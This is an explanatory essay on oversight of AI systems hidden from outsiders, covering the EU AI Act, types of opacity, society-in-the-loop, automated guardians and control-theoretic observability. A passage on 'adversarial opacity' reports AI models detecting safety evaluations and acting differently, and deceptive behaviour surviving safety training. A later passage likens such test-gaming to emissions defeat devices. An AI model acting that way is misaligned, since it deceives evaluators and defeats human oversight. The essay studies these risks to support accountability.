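# Human and public oversight of AI systems that outsiders cannot observe

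## What oversight requires, and what can be hidden

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, judge it against a standard, and step in when it falls short. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for a range of sensitive uses, and most proposals for keeping AI accountable to the public depend on it in some form. Most of them also assume that somebody suitable can see what the system decides. That assumption is reasonable for a public chatbot with millions of users, but much less so for a model that a company uses only for internal work, a classified system in an intelligence service, or a computation whose data stay encrypted throughout.

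A system's operator is the company or public body that runs it. An outside observer is anyone who is neither the operator nor under its authority, such as a member of the public, a journalist, a judge, a regulator or an independent researcher. A system is hidden, in the strict sense, if no outside observer can see either its internal operation or its outputs. The operator may still know a great deal about such a system, and its staff may check every decision the system makes.

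### The oversight cycle

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. The framework models this as an "observe-think-act" loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against their goals, decide what to do, and intervene. The intervention changes the system or the way people use it, and the overseers then start monitoring again.

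The running example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed a haemorrhage (monitoring), concludes that the patient is in danger (assessment), decides to override the result, and rewrites the report (intervention). If the tool keeps missing haemorrhages, the clinical lead may suspend it for that kind of case. Assessing and deciding amount to one act of judgment, so the cycle can be reduced to observing, judging and intervening.

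Each step in oversight has its own preconditions. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring using signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out meaningful signals from noise. Overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to act, so the cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Monitoring gets worse when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". To intervene, overseers need authority, skill, willingness and an action that would help in the time available.

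The last step depends less directly on observation than the others do. Comparing six arrangements for governing AI, Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how it works. But without observation, the regulator has no reason to give the order. Rost also adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part account of accountability, in which a competent body must be able to observe conduct, make the overseen party justify itself, and impose consequences. The loop leaves out the second of these.

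Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly. They reserve "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for governance or review after the event, which mostly detects and repairs failures and sets incentives. In these terms, the radiologist's override is a control that oversight triggers. The distinction is useful, but oversight in this narrower sense still depends on observation. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they hold that an overseer generally has to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components, and how it responds to different kinds of change.

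### Who does the overseeing

The people who might carry out this cycle see very different things. A caseworker who works with the system sees one output at a time and can overturn it. Having a person check or approve a system's decisions is called "human in the loop". Managers at the operator see totals and trends, and they can retrain the system or withdraw it. A regulator sees what the law entitles it to demand and its staff have time to read, and it can impose fines or bans. A court sees what the parties to one dispute present, usually long after the event. The public sees what others publish and what happens to its members. It can vote, complain, sue or take its business elsewhere, but these are slow ways to intervene.

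Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In their examples, a radiologist provides real-time oversight. A system designer provides systemic oversight by tracking performance across many cases, often over days or weeks, to look for drift. A hospital's compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. All three work for the operator or its supplier, so a system can have oversight at every layer and still be invisible to outsiders.

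The best-known legal duty of human oversight has the same shape. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risk, autonomy and context; the provider may build them in, or specify them for the deployer (the Act's word for the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. The people who receive the job must be in a position to do five things:

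- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement where Union or national law considers it disproportionate.

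Nothing in this list gives a court, a journalist or an affected person any information. A deployer could fully comply with Article 14 while using a system that nobody outside its organisation has heard of. The national authorities that enforce the Act get their access to information through other articles. The duty is also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the timetable. According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety legislation.

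Even the person in the loop may see less than the phrase suggests. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which someone approves a decision that the machine has in effect already made, which makes an automated process look as if a human oversees it. An outsider who knows only that "a human reviews every case" cannot distinguish this from real oversight.

### Five layers of a system

Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model that reads each claim for housing benefit and scores it from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to be false. When a score passes 70, the office suspends payment and sends an investigator. Five things about this system may be open or closed to an outsider: its existence; its inputs (claim forms, bank records and other data); its internal operation (the code, the learned parameters and the steps from claim to score); its outputs (the scores); and its effects (suspended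 payments, appeals and unpaid rent).

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count actions as "outputs", along with text and images. If the model stopped the payments by itself, stopping them would be an output too. They also point out that what someone can see depends on their position. A deployer can generally see all of a system's outputs, whereas a company whose online service the system calls sees only the requests that reach it. A deployer could in principle also see all inputs but may choose not to keep them, out of respect for privacy, and a later investigator would then have no record of them to inspect.

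The table follows a journalist who is looking into the welfare office. Each row closes one more layer and keeps the earlier ones closed.

| Layer that closes | What she can still find out | What she has lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | She can run any claim through the model and follow the calculation | Nothing |
| Internal operation | She has claims and their scores, so she can compare error rates between groups of claimants | How the model gets from a claim to a score |
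| Inputs | She can check scores against what investigators later found | Whether nationality or postcode went in; whether similar claims got similar scores |
| Outputs | She knows that the office uses a model and that some payments stopped | Whether a score, a caseworker or a clerical slip stopped a given payment |
| Effects | She knows that the office uses a model | How many people lost money, and who they were |
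| Existence | Nothing | Any reason to ask |

The model becomes a hidden system in the strict sense in the row where the operator closes the outputs to outsiders. The rows are ordered only for convenience, since a real office might publish its source code and keep every score confidential. Effects are hard for an operator to hide because they reach people outside its authority. Each claimant knows about her own letter, even if nobody can collect the letters and find a pattern.

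Existence differs from the other layers because overseeing those layers depends on someone asking about the system, and people can't ask about a system they don't know exists. A claimant who does not know that a model scored her will not request the score or appeal against it. The legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that someone is withholding information from them and can roughly estimate what it is. It is deep when a small group of officials conceals the fact that there is anything to know. A welfare office that refuses to release its model's code keeps a shallow secret, and a journalist can at least challenge the refusal. If the office never mentions the model, the journalist will probably need a leak to learn about it.

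### Unexplained is not the same as hidden

The phrase "black box" covers two largely unrelated conditions, a lack of visibility and a lack of explainability. Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about who uses AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision), and where, why and how they use them. They distinguish this from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output.

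The maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, treats its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed the tool, on the conditions that its scores come with written warnings about its limits and not determine a sentence. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica had no access to the method either, but they had scores and could compare them with what defendants went on to do. Rost reports their finding that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others. People can dispute what that disparity means only because the outputs were open.

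A system can also be easy to understand and still be hidden from outsiders. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and according to Rost, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Research on explaining AI decisions helps only people who can already see those decisions.

### Why outsiders cannot see

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds, and most later discussions start from her division. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates the three sources as deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill), and a mismatch between machine learning's optimisation over very many dimensions and the way humans reason. Only secrecy withholds the material itself. The other two can also prevent people from understanding how a system works,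 but they leave the material visible.

**Secrecy by choice.** An operator can choose not to disclose information about a system. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the usual form, in which developers keep components such as the training data, the training algorithm and the test data inside the organisation, so outsiders cannot examine the system's internal operation. An operator that also keeps the system's use in-house, as AI companies do with models they have not released, hides the outputs as well, and perhaps the model's existence. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this sort of opacity "shallow" (a sense unrelated to Pozen's shallow secrets) because it results from power structures rather than from how the system processes information. Whoever withholds the information could release it at any time.

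If the law protects information about an AI system, a court may uphold a company's refusal to disclose it. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Algorithms, model architecture and technical documentation can all meet that test. Unlike a patent, a trade secret doesn't need an authority's approval. The company asserts protection, and a judge examines the claim only if somebody sues. Confidentiality clauses in procurement contracts can cover information that trade secret law does not. A supplier may even be able to withhold the workings of a system from the public agency that bought and operates it.

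State secrecy goes further because it can hide the fact that a system exists. The AI Act does not apply to systems for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, but Article 49(4) places their registration in a non-public section of the EU database that supervisory bodies can consult. Article 78 requires the authorities that enforce the Act to keep what they learn confidential. A regulator may therefore inspect a system fully and still be unable to tell the public anything about it.

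Requests for documents face the same obstacle. The EU's rules on public access to documents contain exceptions for public security and commercial interests. Patrick Breyer, a politician and activist, asked for the files of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection on travellers. The funding agency released some and withheld others to protect commercial interests, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that a general appeal to the public interest was not enough to override those interests. It gave weight to the project being only research, so the ruling may apply less strongly to a system in daily use. The same court has been firmer with companies that score individuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about automated credit assessment, it required the company to give the allegedly secret information to the authority or court, which then decides how much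 the person concerned may learn.

**Lack of expertise** prevents some people, but not others, from understanding a system's internal operation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as much as on the system, so a system that is understandable in principle may be opaque in practice to the person who has to rely on it. For example, a judge who can't read code learns little from code produced under a court order. This is comparatively easy to remedy, since courts and regulators can hire experts. Managers at the operator may need them too.

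**Complexity.** Hiring experts does not help much when a model has more connections and weights than anyone could examine. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that machine learning systems form their own models of the patterns in data, so some opacity will remain even in principle. This complexity hides a system's internal operation from everyone, including its developers, but does not make its inputs and outputs harder to observe.

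Volume can also make outputs opaque, though more weakly. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised over 1,250 medical devices containing AI by early 2025. Its reviewers can assess any one device, but the total number strains the agency. Rost extends Burrell's division to six forms of opacity, and some of the added forms affect judging more than observing. When standards bodies turn a legal word such as "fairness" into a technical specification, an overseer may see everything but no longer know which standard the legislature meant. When AI companies write their own safety commitments, run the tests and interpret the results, there is no outside judge, and more disclosure will not provide one. Rost presents the six forms as hypotheses, based on one analyst's reading of six cases.

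**Encryption and sealed hardware.** Neither Burrell's three kinds of opacity nor Rost's six cover this cause. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents.

Suppose the welfare office rents computers from a cloud company. With homomorphic encryption, the cloud company processes the claims without seeing the inputs or the scores, although it may well know the program. With a trusted execution environment, the program can be hidden from the company too, unless the hardware issues a signed statement about which program it is running. In both cases the office still reads the scores, but the cloud company is lost as a possible witness. Encryption goes further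 when only the end user holds the key. The operator then can't see the inputs or outputs any more than an outsider can, and the worker beside the system, the manager and the compliance officer have nothing to look at. Encryption does not hide the system's effects or the fact that a computer is running.

An AI system can conceal its behaviour from evaluators by acting differently when it detects a test. The evaluator then sees outputs that the system would not produce in ordinary use. Rost calls this adversarial opacity and cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, along with work by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. The 80% figure measures only how often models recognised a test, not whether they cheated on it, but such recognition removes the usual reason to assume that models behave the same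 way in tests as elsewhere. Unlike ordinary secrecy, this concealment affects the operator as well as outsiders. Even an evaluator who has the weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what the model will do in use.

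## Society as the overseer: the models and what they assume

Article 14 of the AI Act assigns oversight to people who all work for the organisation that uses the system. Other models give part of the work to society at large. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in 2016 that he had first heard the phrase "society in the loop" from his colleague Iyad Rahwan. Rahwan (2017) set out the full model in *Society-in-the-Loop*. He starts from the familiar case of a person supervising a machine, and asks who should supervise when the machine affects nearly everyone.

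### From one supervisor to a whole society

According to Rahwan, a person in the loop does two jobs. She catches mistakes, such as a credit-scoring system rejecting an adult because someone mistyped his age, when his photograph shows he is not a child. She can also be held responsible, which gives her a reason to prevent mistakes. Rahwan includes people at some distance from the system, such as the programmers who spend years developing an autonomous vehicle.

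The arrangement works best when people agree on what the machine is for. A pilot who watches an autopilot can assume that the passengers want to land safely. People have no such agreement about software that steers millions of self-driving cars, selects the news for millions of voters, or allocates labour and resources across an economy. If a car's software puts more weight on protecting its passengers, pedestrians may face more danger. Experts can measure that shift in risk, but however many are involved, they have no special authority to decide whether pedestrians should accept it.

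Rahwan summarizes his answer as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL is society in the loop and HITL is human in the loop. The formula is shorthand for what supervision by experts leaves out. Social contract theory, from Thomas Hobbes in 1651 to John Rawls in the twentieth century, bases a government's legitimacy on the consent of the people it governs. Rahwan treats algorithms with broad effects as a way of governing people, whether or not a government runs them. Society then has to agree how such an algorithm should balance competing values, such as security and privacy, and which groups should receive the benefits and bear the burdens.

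Putting this kind of oversight into practice starts with articulating values. Lawyers and ethicists are good at noticing when a system violates a right, but they don't always express their expectations in terms engineers can implement. Rahwan and his colleagues made an online survey, the Moral Machine, which asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid harming someone. By 2017 it had collected more than 30 million decisions. Researchers can also try to measure public attitudes from what people write on social media.

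People's answers will conflict, so somebody has to negotiate trade-offs. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road deaths but also end driving, so regulators look for a tolerable compromise and keep learning as they go. Autonomous vehicles make the problem harder because their designers can vary far more than one number and the software may change the trade-offs as it learns. One method for settling these trade-offs comes from computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision. Another comes from the philosopher Derek Leben, who would have the car choose as rational people would if they did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. They would pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

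The remaining task is to verify that the system complies with what society agreed. Rahwan expects the whole process to move at roughly the pace of legislation. In the welfare office that scores claims for housing benefit, society would decide how many wrongful suspensions of payments it will tolerate to catch false claims, and then check whether the office stays within that limit. It would not approve each suspension.

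The journalist Walter Lippmann would have doubted that the public could oversee AI systems. Public opinion, he wrote in the 1920s, "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Nobody can be well informed about every policy question, and an expert in medicine is a layperson in monetary policy. Lippmann wanted the public only to check the use of state power, helped by experts and journalists whose disagreements would make the issues easier to understand. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that the public also shapes moral norms. Experts can inform those norms but not dictate them, and society needs them to judge how well both experts and algorithms perform.

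The reply defends the public as a source of values, but it does not show that the public can tell whether a system respects those values. For that, Rahwan's public still needs the disagreeing experts Lippmann described, and those experts need evidence about the system to argue over.

### Behaviour instead of source code

Rahwan thinks society needs to see an AI system's external behaviour. People who ask for transparency often want source code, but he thinks this would help little, because the code of a modern machine learning system reveals little about what the system will do. Discrimination, for example, often arises only when the algorithm interacts with the data. He argues that we already judge people by watching what they do and comparing it with standards of conduct, without examining how their brains work.

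One of his examples is *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), a study of search advertisements by the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney. A search for her own name had produced ads hinting at an arrest record, though she could find no such record, and she tested whether this was part of a pattern. She assembled 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on the names that American parents give mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She then searched the web for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. The photographs she could find confirmed that the names were a fair guide to race. Black people appeared in 88 per cent of the pictures for black-identifying names, and white people appeared in 96 per cent of those for white-identifying names.

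Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name on google.com and on the website of the news agency Reuters, which also carried Google ads. She cleared the browser's cache and cookies before each search so that earlier searches would not influence the result. Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, had more ads than any other advertiser, and its main competitors never used the word "arrest". On Reuters, "arrest" appeared in 60 per cent of Instant Checkmate's ads for black-identifying names (291 of 488) and 48 per cent of its ads for white-identifying names (308 of 638). On Google, where she also counted ads with the word "criminal", the figures were 92 per cent for black-identifying names (335 of 366) and 80 per cent for white-identifying names (53 of 66). The ads appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for anyone of that name.

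Sweeney judged these numbers by a standard from American employment law. Neutral ads made up 40 per cent of the total for black-identifying names on Reuters and 52 per cent for white-identifying names, a ratio of 77 per cent. An employer whose hiring showed a ratio below 80 per cent might have to answer for discrimination, though no such rule applied to the ads. Sweeney also calculates that chance would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters less than once in a thousand times. That figure is probably too low, because her test treats every ad as independent, and ads for the same first name tended to resemble one another. Arrest was mentioned in 81 per cent of the ads for Dustin, a white-identifying name, but in only 25 per cent of those for Imani, a black-identifying name.

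She could not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, not first names. The pattern could have come from the advertiser's choices, Google's choices, or a system that learned which ads people click on for which names, and the right remedy depends on which it was. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that outsiders could not determine the cause without more insight into Google's advertising system than the company would allow, and that both companies denied racial profiling. Rahwan's comparison with people is also imperfect, since a court trying someone for fraud will ask what he intended and may order him to hand over his emails.

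Still, if behaviour matters more than code, a company can keep its code secret without harming oversight much. It also follows, though Rahwan does not say so, that keeping the outputs secret harms oversight a great deal. Sweeney could type in any name, read the result and repeat this thousands of times, but nobody outside the welfare office can submit 2,184 claims under different names and compare the scores.

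Rahwan also envisages professional algorithm auditors, who would test systems against agreed standards. An auditor might feed sample job applications to a hiring algorithm to see whether irrelevant details change the result, or run a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts danger onto pedestrians and cyclists. Rahwan points out that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted cars with "defeat devices" that let them pass the official emissions test even though their emissions controls did not work properly on the road. A self-driving car's software might similarly change its behaviour if it detected an improbable number of ethical dilemmas. That was speculation in 2017, but it is now a practical concern because the frontier models that Rost describes often recognise safety evaluations.

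Rahwan concludes that auditors must test systems before approval and also monitor them continuously in real conditions. Continuous monitoring requires much more access than testing. A company can let an auditor test a model for a week without showing anyone what the model does in the company's research department for the rest of the year.

### Programs that watch programs

Continuous monitoring would take more human attention than anyone is likely to pay for, so Rahwan suggests automating some of it with "oversight programs" that monitor and audit AI systems in use. The idea comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who call these programs AI Guardians in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They argue that people cannot do the job alone because AI systems keep learning after release and may stray from their programmers' guidelines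 in ways nobody can follow in real time. The systems are also opaque and make more and more choices without human input.

Guardians come in several types. An interrogator investigates why something happened, such as a series of drone crashes. An auditor reviews decisions, such as a hospital system's advice on treating intensive care patients. A monitor in a self-driving car makes sure the car does not learn to speed from nearby human drivers. An enforcer might warn a military contractor about repeated hacking, then alert its clients or suspend its clearance if the contractor ignored the warnings. A guardian does not have to be smarter than the system it watches, as long as the system cannot outwit it. The Etzionis compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects.

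The Etzionis disagree with Rahwan about where the values should come from. They think it is impractical to ask every user for her ethical preferences, and equally problematic to rely on what the community considers ethical. Where the law leaves a choice to individuals, such as whether to give to charity, they would use an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's values from her past conduct, partly from data on her own computer. An ethics bot could let a car drive the way its owner would like, but it is less clear how the bot could determine what the owner owes to pedestrians. That kind of conflict led Rahwan to the social contract.

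An oversight program saves people the work of watching, but it needs access just as a human observer does. Outsiders sometimes have that access already. Rahwan mentions browser plug-ins that allow independent audits of what online advertising platforms tell their advertisers. But a monitor inside a car has to be installed by somebody with control over the car. The Etzionis expect programmers to introduce some guardians at the request of owners and users, and courts and law enforcement to employ others. They hold that the people who build and use the technology must have the final say over the guardians too, because those people bear responsibility for it. If a guardian reports only to the operator, it becomes a second hidden system for outsiders to oversee.

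### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists had studied a similar problem decades earlier. A legislature delegates power to government agencies but sees little of how they use it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can respond. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for breaches in a sample of what agencies do, for instance by reading documents and holding hearings, and hopes to deter other breaches. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress waits for complaints. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

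McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols take up legislators' time, much of it on decisions nobody objects to, and because they check only a sample, they may miss the breaches voters care about. With alarms, other people look for breaches at their own expense. A legislature that appears to neglect oversight may therefore have arranged for others to do it.

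Scholars continued to disagree about whether this was enough. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expected expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power amounted to giving it away, and another that assumed oversight would control the problem. Much depends on who raises the alarm. An industry association with lawyers may complain even when an agency has done its job properly, and a benefit claimant who has been treated badly may not complain at all.

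Both methods apply readily to AI. An auditor who samples a hiring algorithm's decisions is patrolling, and a defendant who appeals his risk score is raising an alarm. Sweeney did some of both. She started from ads that appeared for names like her own and then searched for 2,184 other names.

Patrols and alarms fail in different ways when an operator hides a system. Inspectors on patrol cannot examine the system without a right of entry, but if they know it exists, they at least know that they have not seen it. Alarms depend on complaints, and a claimant who does not know that a model scored her can complain only about the decision, although her complaint may later serve as evidence. An overseer who waits for complaints about the model will therefore receive none and may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

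### What each model takes for granted

All these models require that someone can see what the system does, that whoever sees the outputs can judge them, and that whoever judges them can intervene. Models that rely on complaints also require that the people affected know a machine affected them. The models differ in who must meet these conditions.

| Model | What the overseer must see | Must affected people know a machine was involved? | Who judges | How the overseer intervenes |
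|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Each output, from inside the organisation | No | The person who checks the decision | Overrides or stops the system |
| Society in the loop | Outputs in ordinary use, over long periods | Yes, if the public is to object; an auditor can work without this | Auditors and journalists, against values that the public sets | Regulation, industry standards, elections |
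| Oversight programs | Outputs, and often how the system changes as it learns | No | A program, against rules that someone has written down | Alerts a person or triggers a restriction |
| Police patrol | A fair sample of decisions | No | Inspectors or legislators, against the law | Orders, budgets, new legislation |
| Fire alarm | The effects, with enough detail to suspect a breach | Yes, if the complaint is to concern the machine | The complainant, then a court or the legislature | Individual remedies, pressure on the agency |

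Only a human in the loop and an oversight program controlled by the operator can work when no outsider sees the system's outputs. The other arrangements require outsiders to see the outputs, or at least to know enough about effects to connect them to the system. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. For example, a researcher with perfect data may have no power.

### Setting values without checking them

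Hiding a system's outputs affects Rahwan's three tasks differently. People can set values without seeing the system. Participants in the Moral Machine made 30 million decisions about imaginary accidents without seeing any car's software. Voters could likewise demand a law that bars welfare offices from counting a claimant's nationality against her. The law would bind every office, including one whose model is unknown to outsiders.

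Society can still partly negotiate trade-offs. People can agree in principle on how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable, but Rahwan's version of the task begins by quantifying the harm to third parties, which he notes is difficult when the harm arises through long causal chains or opaque code. If outsiders cannot see the scores either, they have to negotiate using only the operator's estimates, and the operator has an interest in making the harm look small.

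Verifying compliance means comparing what the system did with what the rule requires, but an outsider who cannot see the outputs knows only the rule. Suppose the law allows the welfare office's model to cause wrongful suspensions for at most 2 per cent of honest claimants, and appeals records show that the office as a whole wrongly suspended 3 per cent. If caseworkers also suspend payments on their own initiative, the model may have caused nearly all of those errors, which would be a serious breach, or very few, which would comply.

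Rahwan thinks that human values and AI evolve together, and he points to the way attitudes to privacy changed as smartphones and the internet proved useful. A public that never learns how its rules worked out has little basis for revising them, so over time its values suffer too. In the social contract theory of Hobbes and his successors, strangers can cooperate because a third party enforces their agreements. Without verification, the algorithmic contract depends on the operator's good faith.

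### When observers can see and still fail

Visible outputs do not guarantee oversight either. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that being able to see a system is enough to understand and govern it, and set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Sweeney, for example, could see the ads in her study but could not find out why they appeared and had no power to change them.

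Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys policies that rely on people to protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green finds that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad algorithmic advice, reject good advice, and are poor judges of how accurate a prediction is. He also argues that the policies themselves cause harm. They give governments a false sense of security in adopting algorithms, and they make vendors and policymakers less accountable for failures because a human overseer could have rejected the algorithm's decision.

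Ito anticipated part of this in 2016, when he discussed machines that might help decide on bail and parole. A human judge might grow complacent and let the machine run the system, or might wrongly overrule it so often that it would be better to prevent her from doing so. Yet at a meeting he describes, a philosopher and several members of the clergy thought it was more important for judges to be human than to reach the correct answer. If they are right, a person in the loop may be worth having for legitimacy even if she catches few errors. This differs from the claim in most oversight policies, and it gives no reason to expect better decisions.

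Recent evidence mostly supports Green. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that combined people with AI. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones. They also did worse where the AI was better than the human, and improved where it was not. If this pattern holds, a person may add less to decisions as models get better. The benchmark is demanding, however, since a combination can do worse than the better partner and still beat the other. The studies also measured task performance, which is not quite the same as the ability to catch a rare but serious violation.

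*Humanwashing* is a position paper with no new experiments. Its title refers to the use of phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system look good without showing what the human does. A nominal reviewer can also reduce what outsiders are entitled to know. Wilson and colleagues read EU data protection law as granting certain rights to information and explanation only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so an operator that adds a human signature may take its decisions outside those rules. European data protection authorities have insisted that token involvement does not count. But to rely on that, a claimant would have to show what the reviewer did with her case, and she lacks that kind of information.

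Wilson and colleagues also object to the metaphor of a loop. In a control loop, such as a person steering a remote robot, information flows from the machine to the person and instructions flow back. They argue that deployed decision systems usually lack this return path. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" means only being kept informed. The objection can be extended to society in the loop. A public that reads an annual report about the welfare office's model is in the loop in the everyday sense, but it enters a control loop only if its reaction can change the model or stop the office from using it.

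Green's evidence mainly concerns people who review individual decisions, so it counts less against society as an overseer. An alert reviewer who approved Instant Checkmate's ads one at a time could have missed the disparity, because no single ad shows it. Sweeney found it by comparing more than a thousand ads. Auditors and researchers can find such patterns even if caseworkers cannot, provided they have the outputs.

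Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit its case to democratic review. This would give the public a say while it can still refuse, but only if the agency discloses that it plans to use an algorithm. A secretive operator is more likely to promise that a person checks every decision. It can make that promise without giving outsiders any access, and Green's evidence suggests the promise is worth little.

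## Can a system be overseen if it cannot be observed?

Hiding a system's outputs defeats most of the arrangements in which society monitors machines. A stronger claim is that it defeats all of them, because nobody can oversee what they cannot observe. This sounds like a truism, but it depends on an argument with four premises:

1. To oversee a system, an overseer must be able to correct its breaches of a standard.
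2. To correct a breach, she must be able to tell it from compliance.
3. To tell them apart, she needs evidence that would differ between the two.
4. A hidden system gives outside observers no such evidence.

If all four premises are true, outside observers cannot oversee a hidden system. This conclusion applies only to outsiders, since the welfare office's own managers can see every score. The weakest premise is that hidden systems give no evidence. The other three hold with some revision.

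### Correcting a breach without finding it

Much oversight aims to prevent breaches, so that there is nothing to correct. Manheim and Homewood, for example, count testing a system for weaknesses before release as preventive oversight. A legislature might also set a heavy fine for wrongful suspensions of benefits, and a nervous welfare office might comply for years without anyone correcting it. But testing prevents a failure only if somebody acts on the result, and Manheim and Homewood hold that all preventive oversight needs some form of control to take effect. The fine deters the office only if it thinks evidence of a wrongful suspension could reach a court. Limits built into the system are a better counterexample, because they work whether or not anyone is watching, though outsiders who rely on them need some reason to believe that the operator installed them.

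A more serious problem is that an overseer can correct breaches she has not identified. For example, a court could order the welfare office to repay every claimant whose payments it suspended that year. The order would correct every wrongful suspension without the judge knowing which ones were wrongful, though it would also repay claimants who had lied on the form.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd work out how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state without observing it. They treat reducing this uncertainty as a prerequisite for control and measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Their main theorem is that a controller that observes the system can outperform the best one that doesn't by at most the number of bits of information it gains from observing.

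In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, flipping the system without observing it leaves the odds unchanged, but a controller that observes the state can always end up with 0. If the controller could set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it wouldn't need to observe it. The court's repayment order and a ban both work this way.

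An overseer who cannot tell breach from compliance can still correct breaches if she treats both cases alike. Supervisory control theory, which studies systems that move from one discrete event to the next, has an exact version of this condition. A supervisor sees some of the events, can block some of them, and tries to hold the system to a specification. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor that produces exactly the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. Observability is based on the principle that two states the supervisor cannot distinguish should require the same action, according to *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2018).

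This requires much less than full visibility. A judge who wants to reverse only the unlawful suspensions needs to tell them apart from the lawful ones, but she doesn't need to know whether a claimant scored 71 or 90 if the law treats both suspensions the same way. The premise holds when read as a condition on selective correction.

### When readings cannot reveal a state

An overseer may know something about a system before she has any evidence from it. Suppose inspectors have examined similar models in other cities and found that three in ten broke the law. A judge could reasonably suspect the local model too, and legislators might ban all such models. But the judge would be just as suspicious if the local model complied perfectly. Background knowledge can justify a policy towards a class of systems and help an overseer decide where to look first. To learn whether this particular model is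 breaking the law, an overseer needs evidence that would be different if it complied.

Control theory has a precise test for whether such evidence exists. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from the readings it produces over time. Rudolf Kálmán introduced this concept for linear systems. The readings can be anything that reaches the observer, including side effects.

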